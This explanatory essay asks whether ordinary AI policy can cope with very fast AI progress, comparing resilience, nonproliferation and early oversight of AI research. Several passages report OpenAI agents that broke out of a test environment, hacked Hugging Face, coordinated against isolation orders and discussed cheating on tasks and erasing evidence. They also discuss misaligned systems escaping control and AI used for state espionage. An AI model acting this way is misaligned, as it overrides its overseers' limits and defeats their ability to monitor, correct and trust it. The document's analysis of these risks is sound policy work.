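# Is ordinary AI policy enough if AI capabilities grow very fast?

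## What counts as ordinary policy, and what fast growth would change

AI policy consists of the laws, agency rules and public spending that governments use to try to influence how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Most of it follows the usual process, in which someone drafts a bill, committees amend it, a legislature votes, an agency writes the detailed rules, and companies get time to comply. This commonly takes a year or more from proposal to effect. The delay was tolerable for cars and medicines because those products changed slowly enough that a rule still fit when it took effect.

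AI may not stay that slow. AI systems now do a good part of the work of building their successors, and some researchers expect the whole field to move several times faster as a result. Suppose a law takes eighteen months and AI research runs at five times its present pace throughout. By the time the law takes effect, AI will have advanced as much as it would in seven and a half years at today's pace. For comparison, seven and a half years before December 2026 was the summer of 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph and not much more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude that progress in such a period would outrun normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence came in. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders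 of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Ordinary and extraordinary policy

Ordinary AI policy means rules and spending that come through normal lawmaking and existing agencies. Much of it predates current AI systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give several examples in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, including those that use AI. Aviation regulators apply existing safety standards to AI in aircraft. Regulators license self-driving cars and can revoke the licence; Cruise, a robotaxi company, fell behind its competitor Waymo partly because it lost its licence. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. A law that makes AI developers publish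 their safety tests is also ordinary policy, as is public money for hospitals to repair their software or for workers to retrain.

The contrasting term became prominent in May 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), asked whether AI is a normal technology. Where danger is concerned he thought not, and he wrote of "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He did not define the phrase precisely. Kapoor and Narayanan, whose work he was discussing, supplied a definition in a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe a spectrum with three marks:

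1. The measure is precautionary. It restricts an activity because of harm that someone anticipates, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model falls on the company that made it and on the public that would have used it, while the criminal who would have misused it is someone else.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

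A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan also treat a precautionary measure as more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative could deal with the same risk.

They place voluntary commitments by companies to let outsiders evaluate models before release near the low end of the spectrum, and they call US export controls on advanced chips modest, since countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. They rank both well below licensing regimes that give a government continuing authority over which models companies may release, and well below limits on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. They also ask whether supporters of such controls would go on to require approval for every new release, or restrict the movement of researchers between countries.

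Precaution alone cannot make a measure extraordinary in any strong sense. Drug regulators require evidence of safety before sale, and hardly anyone calls that an emergency power. The second mark fits misuse much better than accidents. If a company's own research system escapes its operators' control, the company is responsible, so a rule that binds the company does not fall on a bystander. A statute limiting automated AI research, passed after the usual hearings and votes, might therefore have only the first mark, precaution. An executive order with the same content would also have the third, because it would skip those hearings and votes. People who accept the definition can still disagree about whether a given proposal is extraordinary, in part because they disagree about who would be causing the harm.

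### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. In its complete form, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a system can design and develop its own successor without human help. The loop might produce an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, whatever the cause.

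The loop would begin once an AI system could do a researcher's job. A leading AI company, which now employs thousands of researchers, could then run many copies of the system on computers it already has. Chan and colleagues estimate that the copies would be equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, if running costs stay near today's. The copies would look for ways to make the next system more capable or cheaper to run. A more capable system would get more out of each experiment, and a cheaper one would let the company run more copies on the same machines, so the next round would start with a larger and better workforce. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because an improved program can be used in the research almost at once, whereas an improved chip usually requires years of manufacturing and construction first.

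Such a loop need not lead to runaway growth. Improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and a growing workforce could then only hold progress steady, or not even that. Experiments also need computing power, and training a large model takes months. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out the mathematics of how long one trip round the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could also be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a point, a less dramatic possibility that people tend to overlook.

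Writers define "fast" AI progress differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds people in virtually every domain. He called decades or centuries slow, months to years moderate, and minutes to days fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years. In this report, "fast" means months to about two years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. That is fast for policy, because the whole change could happen in the time it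 takes to make one law.

All this was mostly theory until recently. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, at 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation by mid-August. OpenAI also judged that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at both companies still choose most of what to work on, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress, as Anthropic concedes. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Some outside researchers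 are unconvinced, including Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who told Scientific American that he thinks the big companies are jumping on a "hype train".

### Fast in the laboratory, slow outside it

Faster research does not by itself make the rest of the world change faster. Capability is what the best system in a laboratory can do, and diffusion is the spread of that capability into products, firms and daily life. Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages. First, a system with some capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then widely used products incorporate that capability. Finally, the effects begin to show in productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting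 different stages.

The gap between the stages can be very long. When American manufacturers adopted electricity, productivity gains lagged by two to four decades. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and organised workers. They see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that use made up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. However, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Very capable systems might also help organisations to adopt them, which electricity could not do, and that possibility makes the historical lag a weaker guide than it looks. Some obstacles would remain, because more intelligence, as Favaro and Clark put it, "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates".

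Capability growth and diffusion can each be fast or slow, which gives four cases.

| | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow capability growth** | The electricity pattern. Rules trail the technology by years and can still catch up with it. | Familiar systems spread quickly. Effects on jobs and consumers come early, but the systems themselves hold fewer surprises. |
| **Fast capability growth** | Laboratories hold systems far beyond anything on sale, while shops, offices and economic statistics look much as before. | New capabilities reach firms, governments and criminals in quick succession, and rules for laboratories and rules for products both arrive late. |

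Fast capability growth is especially hard for a government to handle when diffusion is slow. The government would get no warning from ordinary indicators such as unemployment, and the important events would take place in internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own models (often unreleased ones) for its own work. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research this way without anyone outside seeing it.

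Slow diffusion also protects some things better than others. It gives accountants time to adjust, because an accounting firm has to reorganise before it can replace anyone, but it gives a hospital much less time to protect its computer network, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise anything. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and base their argument about misuse instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society builds up its defences.

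### Sufficient, worthwhile, and how much

People who ask whether ordinary policy is enough often mix up three questions that have different answers. The first is whether a government that did ordinary policy well would need anything more drastic. The second is whether the world is better for having ordinary policy. The third is how much of the available effort it should get, given that legislators' time, expert staff and political goodwill are all limited.

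Suppose a town on a river can afford a levee high enough to stop a two-metre flood, but hydrologists cannot rule out a three-metre one. The levee is insufficient, because the larger flood would go over it. It may still be well worth building, because two-metre floods do happen and each would otherwise wreck the town. To show that it was not worth building, someone would need a further argument, such as that small floods are very unlikely or that the levee would tempt people to build houses on the flood plain. How to split the budget between the levee and an evacuation plan is a separate question, which depends on the odds of each flood and on what the next pound would achieve in either place. The town could reasonably decide that the levee is worthwhile and that most of the new money should go to evacuation.

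Whether ordinary AI policy is enough is a separate question from whether it is worth having. If reporting duties and liability could not cope with an intelligence explosion, they would be insufficient for that case but might still be worth having. A transparency law could also do some good without deserving most of a legislature's attention. Sufficiency also depends on the type of harm. Rules that deal adequately with a faulty medical device may be useless against a research system that escapes its operators' control.

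People who have thought about the problem fall into roughly five camps:

- Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI will transform society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that governments should get better at normal policymaking and invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm.
- Chan and colleagues think ordinary measures are useful but would fall short in an intelligence explosion, so they want governments to gain a view into the laboratories now and to prepare ways of constraining and adapting to one.
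- Others would strengthen institutions first, on the ground that any later measure will depend on agencies with the staff and authority to carry it out.
- Pachocki and those who agree with him would slow AI development as needed for safety work and policy to keep up, with mandatory safety standards that a developer must meet before it goes further.
- The last camp would have states delay superintelligence by treaty.

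The boundaries are loose. Pachocki also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on both sides of the "normal technology" dispute support measures including transparency requirements, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They wrote that they had yet to see the US federal government take concrete action on these measures.

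## The case that ordinary policy is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and they don't think governments can leave it alone. They claim that governments can manage AI with the tools they have used for other powerful technologies, provided they use them well, and that drastic controls would make people less safe. Their economic argument is about how slowly organisations change, and their safety argument is about whether people can defend themselves against misuse and keep control of the systems they run. The two arguments share few premises. In a September 2025 guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. Derek Thompson is one such reader.

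### Why the economy would change slowly

The economic half of the case depends on AI capabilities spreading slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and harms arise mainly as a capability spreads beyond the laboratory, and that faster research does little to shorten this stage. They say in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this part of their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods could speed up without limit. If they are right, a government worried about jobs does not need to care much whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

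Narayanan and Kapoor draw much of their evidence from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In real hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its correct predictions in testing were cases a doctor had already spotted. This problem came to light only after hospitals started using the tool. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues also collected about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as criminal sentencing and child protection. Most of the software used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

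AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve by a similar loop, in which better software permits more driving, which yields data for better software. But that loop took more than twenty years because every round put people at risk. Adoption can be slow even when nothing dangerous is involved. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

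Narayanan and Kapoor recommend familiar policies, including training for workers, stronger safety nets, and possibly taxes on AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts. Thompson accepted the economic picture in May 2026, when American growth was about average and unemployment was under 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable.

I find this half of the case quite convincing for existing firms in regulated trades. It is weaker for new firms, which could build themselves around AI from the start and would have no old habits to change. But they would still need licences, customers and someone who can be held legally liable, and a better model would not provide these.

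### Attackers do not wait for diffusion

None of this slows down an attacker, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *Scaling Intelligence*, Vinh Nguyen's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes an example that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Claude to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. The model did 80 to 90% of the work.

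Kapoor and Narayanan base their argument about misuse on the balance between attack and defence, and put little faith in training models to refuse harmful requests. In phishing, for example, an attacker tricks an employee into giving away a password. The attacker might ask a model to summarise the employee's public profile and then write them a friendly, persuasive email. Marketing departments make the same requests every day, and nothing in the requests reveals the attacker's plan, which exists only in the attacker's own software. A model strict enough to refuse them would be useless for ordinary work. Refusals do deter casual wrongdoers, but the main defences have to be in the systems and people being attacked: email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and trained staff.

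People who think ordinary policy is enough cite cybersecurity as their main precedent. The early internet allowed worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, to do billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, testing code automatically, issuing fixes faster, and paying "bug bounties" to people who reported flaws, all without anyone rationing computers.

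Automated tools for finding software flaws are an even closer parallel to AI. A fuzzer feeds a program many strange inputs until something breaks. A symbolic execution engine works through the paths a program could take and calculates which inputs would cause a fault. Both have long been far better than any unaided person at finding certain kinds of flaw, and both are free to download. They came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders funded much of their development and partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems being tested. Google has since added language models to its own fuzzing tools. Kapoor and Narayanan question why the step from fuzzers to language models should require emergency powers if society could absorb the step from human bug-hunters to fuzzers.

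They acknowledge that the earlier transition caused harm. For a time attackers had the advantage, and fifteen-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines. Earlier government action might have prevented some of that harm. They also expect real danger now for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which have never defended themselves well. They propose public investment, such as bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products, and "red-teaming" (hiring friendly attackers to find weaknesses) for organisations that could not afford it themselves.

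One weakness in the parallel with fuzzers is that a fuzzer only reports a crash. Someone with skill then has to work out whether the crash is exploitable, write the attack, choose victims and carry it out, and the shortage of such people has limited the number of attacks. In the campaign that Nguyen describes, the model did most of that work. Defenders can save labour too, but finding a flaw in a hospital's network does not repair it. Repairs depend on budgets, suppliers and staff who cannot switch off the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that new technology spreads slowly. Organisations that take years to adopt a useful technology will probably also take years to adopt a defence.

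**Biosecurity** is the other case. A model may explain something that once required an expert, but a person who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, specialised equipment, and laboratory skills that come with practice. Governments can intervene at each step without restricting AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and authorities can track who acquires hazardous materials. Trusted experts can use AI to try to get past these checks, then report the gaps they find. Such measures work equally well against someone who learned the method from a textbook, so Narayanan and Kapoor object to calling bioterrorism an AI risk at all. They think the label draws money towards controls on AI and away from pandemic defences that governments have neglected for years.

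This is good advice whatever one thinks of AI, but it is a weaker argument than the cyber case that nothing more is needed. Software defenders learned from a long series of attacks, most of which did financial damage that could be reversed. Learning to stop engineered pandemics the same way would mean going through outbreaks that kill people.

### The case against nonproliferation

The main alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Its supporters often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It has been partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no equivalent for AI because the main techniques are public,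 a rival state can match the leading models within months, and openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

Given that short lag, nonproliferation controls would delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, and the important question would be what defenders do with that time. Keeping a capability scarce for years would take more than restricting chips. The government would also need to limit open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and then decide which models anyone may release. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computing centres. Kapoor and Narayanan think the next powerful digital technology would raise the same demand for controls, and they ask anyone who favours such controls to state in advance where they would stop.

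People who think ordinary policy is enough take a warning from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. In the same period, the federal government tried to hold back encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. It restricted exports, proposed a "backdoor" through which officials could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action undid most of this, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. Officials had been right that criminals would use encryption, but they had badly underestimated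 how much everyone else would need it.

Encryption is a convenient example, however, because it mainly protects the person who uses it. A government could be wrong about encryption but right about a system that breaks into other people's computers. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mention an opposite precedent, in which terrorists' use of dynamite led to an expansion of FBI surveillance that the country accepted.

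Their more persuasive objection is that nonproliferation can fail all at once. Someone might steal a model's weights or find a much cheaper way to train one, and a country that had relied on scarcity would have few defences left. Concentrating AI in a few models and companies also brings risks. In the 2000s worms spread easily because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could likewise expose every product built on it. If only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees can study those models closely for dangers. Resilience spreads the work of protection over many organisations, so a single failure matters less.

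### Toner's version: use the delay

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, reaches a similar conclusion from more alarming premises in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that people will try, and that society is not ready. But she disagrees that only strict nonproliferation can help. She argues mainly against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous AI from malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

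Toner bases her argument on the difference between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best system can do at a given moment, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive, and only a few organisations can afford it, while a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce once somebody has achieved it. A capability that first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to suspect anyone who owned enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

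AI does have a physical bottleneck at the frontier, because training a leading model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Toner thinks export controls could realistically limit how many players assemble that many, but they cannot stop someone from running a model with last year's capabilities in a basement.

Toner proposes using what she calls an adaptation buffer instead of trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities scarce permanently. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have some dangerous ability, and it ends when that ability is widely available. During that time, governments and companies would harden infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and get new defensive tools into use. They could lengthen the buffer by forecasting better or by temporarily delaying the open release of new capabilities. Toner favours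 both, so she accepts some restrictions but opposes making restriction the main strategy.

A hypothetical example shows how this depends on speed. Suppose experts see a capability coming six months before a laboratory achieves it, and open models match it twelve months after that. This leaves a buffer of eighteen months. If hospitals need a year to replace vulnerable equipment, they finish with six months to spare. Now suppose all AI development moves three times as fast, including the work of copying the leaders. The buffer falls to six months, and hospitals, which still need a year, finish six months too late.

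The short lag that Kapoor and Narayanan use against nonproliferation therefore counts against resilience too, unless the defensive work starts well before the danger is clear. By November 2026 the lag was no longer theoretical. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had been able to compromise the Firefox browser. GLM's developer has released earlier versions with open weights. Firefox has had many years of the bounties and automated testing that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. Its users can also install a repair within days, which most hospitals could not do.

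Toner writes that she wouldn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. She still prefers adaptation to a permanent clampdown, which she thinks would work even less well and would take away people's freedom. These reasons make resilience the better option against misuse, but they don't show that it is enough, and Toner doesn't claim that it is.

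### Thompson's objection

All general-purpose technologies bring risks that earlier ones did not prepare anyone for, but Thompson finds AI stranger than the rest because it develops abilities that its developers did not foresee. A car manufacturer may not know how cars will change cities, but it knows that next year's model will not gain abilities unrelated to driving. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He is therefore willing to let the government keep some products off the market.

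Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that surprise is the best reason for resilience. In their guide, they say policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee, and they call prediction a false comfort. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether or not anyone predicted it. But this argument only works for general-purpose defences. Screening DNA orders helps because biologists already know which sequences to look for, and nobody can design a specific defence like this against a method of attack that nobody has thought of.

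Unforeseen abilities are a fairly strong reason to hold a new model back until people have had time to find out what it can do. Kapoor and Narayanan don't really dispute this, and say that evaluations before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. The harder disagreement is over what to do when an evaluation finds something alarming. Thompson would let the government forbid the model's sale. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect a comparable model to appear elsewhere within months, and would want those months spent on defence. Thompson has not set out what his restrictions would be or how long they would last, so it is hard to say how he would deal with the comparable model.

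His concern has since moved to a danger that involves no malicious user. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, discusses an incident that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had analysed in August. A group of OpenAI's agents, working together without authorisation, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, discussing how to cheat on their tasks and erase the evidence.

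### Where the argument is weakest

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States is bad at the normal policymaking their approach relies on. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and find money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to get warnings quickly to thousands of schools and utilities. Decades of added procedures and veto points have made all of this slow. In May 2026, the federal effort they could point to on coordinating against AI cyber risks was a letter of recommendations from members of Congress. Much of the appeal of restrictions is that a president can impose them on a few companies with one order.

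A fair comparison of resilience and nonproliferation has to assume that the actual government, not a more competent one, would carry out both. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for government failure, warning that if policymakers don't invest in resilience, events will force them into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. They see this as a reason to repair the normal policy process, which will be needed for every later technology as well. They may be right, but Washington has failed to make that repair for decades and is unlikely to finish it during a takeoff lasting months to two years. Their argument shows that ordinary policy might be enough against misuse if governments became much better at it in time.

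Loss of control is the more serious gap. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, the most speculative of the risks they considered. They meant that researchers do not yet know whether the true risk is zero, but could find out through further study. They compared it with an asteroid that astronomers at first gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until more observations settled whether it would. No amount of study could settle in the same way whether a nuclear war will happen.

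They also expected people to keep control of AI. A company will not trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at unimportant ones, so a system that misreads its instructions should fail while its decisions are still unimportant. Engineers can give a system only the access it needs, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. Deception by AI systems is an engineering problem, and engineers can use AI to detect it. If all this fails, the defences that protect a power grid from criminals will also help to protect it from a rogue system.

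Much of this is sensible, and a tighter test environment might well have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. But the incident happened during testing, when failures are supposed to do little harm, and before any sector regulator or customer, such as a hospital, could reject the system. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on the many later steps between a capability and its effects, but those steps do not exist for a system that does harm from inside the company that built it. A system used for AI research also needs wide access to code and computing power to be useful, which makes its access hard to limit.

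Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. Three, which include protecting a free press, building expertise in government and creating early-warning systems, would help however AI develops. The fourth includes releasing models openly and making AI widely available for defence. They say these measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing them anyway, cautiously, and being ready to change course. To do that in time, a government would need to notice quickly that AI was no longer developing as a normal technology.

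Narayanan has recently been more open to this possibility. The 2025 guide already conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrived. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement came along, though he was not very worried about it. He and Kapoor concede more about what they call strong AGI in a joint essay with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

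In a note that September, Narayanan argued that people will keep doing the parts of research that are hard to specify, and that this human bottleneck is essential for staying in control. He still thought self-improvement need not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems. But he thought control could break down if the self-improvement loop ran entirely without people. He called that loop a better target for regulation than compute thresholds, rules that apply once a developer uses more than a set amount of computing power.

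Such a rule could still be ordinary policy if a legislature passed it in the normal way. But it would differ from nearly everything else they recommend, because it would govern how companies develop AI before anyone outside the company has used the resulting system. To enforce it, a regulator would have to know how a company uses its own unreleased models. Work on hospital networks or DNA orders would not provide that information.

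## The case that ordinary policy helps but falls short

Chan and colleagues want governments to begin by finding out what companies do with their unreleased models. Many of their proposals are ordinary policy, such as reporting duties, audits and money for medical defences. They differ from Narayanan and Kapoor mainly over timing, because they want the rules and the people to enforce them in place before AI research speeds up sharply.

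Several of the paper's 22 authors work for companies that these rules would bind. Besides Pachocki, they include Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Anton Korinek, who has posts at the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, adds that Dawn Song of Berkeley is also Meta's vice president of AI research, and that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. People in these jobs have a reason to exaggerate how powerful their products will become, and large companies can usually bear the cost of regulation more easily than small rivals. But they also see internal data that outsiders don't, and they are asking for auditors in their own offices and a way to switch off their own experiments. The paper's policy argument also holds even if an intelligence explosion is only a serious possibility.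 Whether one happens depends largely on whether AI research labour grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

### Why less time is dangerous

Chan and colleagues worry about fields where AI speeds up the threat more than the remedy. If AI sped up both equally, attackers and defenders would finish in the same order as before, and speed would matter much less. In their example, AI could help someone design a dangerous virus and could also help a laboratory design the vaccine. But the virus then spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture the vaccine, deliver it, and inject it into one person at a time.

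To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without AI it takes two years to design the virus, one year to design the vaccine, and another year to make the vaccine and give it to everyone. If AI makes all design work ten times faster, the attacker needs about ten weeks. The defenders design their vaccine in about five weeks but still need a year for manufacturing and injections, so they take about thirteen months in total. Both sides used to take two years, but now the attacker is more than five times as fast. Even an instant vaccine design would save the defenders only five more weeks. They would gain much more from spare factories, stocks of protective equipment and a distribution plan, all of which somebody has to arrange before the outbreak.

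Official procedure can also delay a remedy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine. A key meeting on its emergency authorisation in the United States took place almost a month after the trial results were announced. One possible reason is that the Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, a period that more computing power would not shorten.

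The outlook is more hopeful in computer security, where Chan and colleagues think defence might keep pace with attack, though slow organisations could still hold defenders back. The order in which capabilities arrive also matters, because a model that can help design a pathogen might appear before anyone has built adequate safeguards against its misuse.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for the research organisation Forethought, expect the same mismatch far beyond AI itself. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers needed to match it, grows at least 25-fold a year. Once AI effort catches up with human effort, the total will grow at roughly the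 AI rate.

They allow for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would then require total research effort to grow about six hundredfold over the ten years, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates such rapid change by compressing the history of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this compressed timeline, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been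 "quite different and filled with far more risks".

The estimate of a century of progress in a decade is less certain than it looks, because many fields depend on slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply partly that progress is an average, so mathematics and computing might supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still. But a hundred years of new mathematics would strain governments much less than a hundred years of new weapons, and most of the dangers MacAskill and Moorhouse describe involve physical things that somebody has to build and test. They also argue that researchers who could do almost unlimited analysis would learn far more from each experiment, which is plausible but hard to quantify. The dangerous technologies may well arrive later than the estimate implies, but even at a third of the speed, governments would face more than thirty years of change in a decade.

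### Losing oversight of the research

Staff at AI companies find many faults in AI systems just by working on them, and automation reduces their involvement in that work. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. As this share grows, people have fewer chances to notice problems, and eventually they lose the expertise to recognise them. Companies could have AI systems check other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to make this reliable, and recent models have become harder to oversee.

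An AI system that helps to train its successor may choose some of the training data and write some of the code, so an unnoticed misalignment could pass from one generation to the next. Ordinary product regulation assumes that a company can recall a faulty product and replace it with a sound one, but a replacement that the faulty system helped to build may have the same fault.

A misaligned system might also escape its developer's environment. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated over a makeshift message board despite orders to work in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might keep running outside their developer's computers, in networks that would be hard to contain. They say a loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

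Olson (2026) writes in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most caused no known real-world harm. These incidents are good evidence that companies don't fully control their models' behaviour, but much weaker evidence that any model could escape permanently.

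### Power, and problems that alignment would not solve

Courts, elections, rival companies and rival states can restrain the powerful only while nobody can outwit all the others. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could give someone that ability. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might threaten or attack first. Within a country, a few people with secret access to the best AI systems could use that access to manipulate the officials who are supposed to restrain them.

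MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how automation could also make a dictator more secure. A dictator now depends on soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom might refuse an order or change sides. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, the dictator would need far fewer people to cooperate.

In this example the AI does exactly what its owner wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue that alignment is not the only challenge, and that an obedient superintelligence could not be relied on to solve the rest. They list many other challenges. Insect-sized armed drones could become cheap, and one for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. A country or company could use a temporary lead to claim most of the accessible resources in space. Legislators might have to decide whether some AI systems deserve legal rights, with no agreement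 on whether they are conscious. Some of these problems would arise before a superintelligence could help, and people who had used AI to seize power would be unlikely to ask it to take that power away.

Most AI laws cover the companies that build models or the products they sell. Safety tests for chatbots, for example, don't determine who owns an asteroid. In a wider sense, ordinary policy also includes existing space law and arms control, which could address some of these issues, but treaties take years to negotiate.

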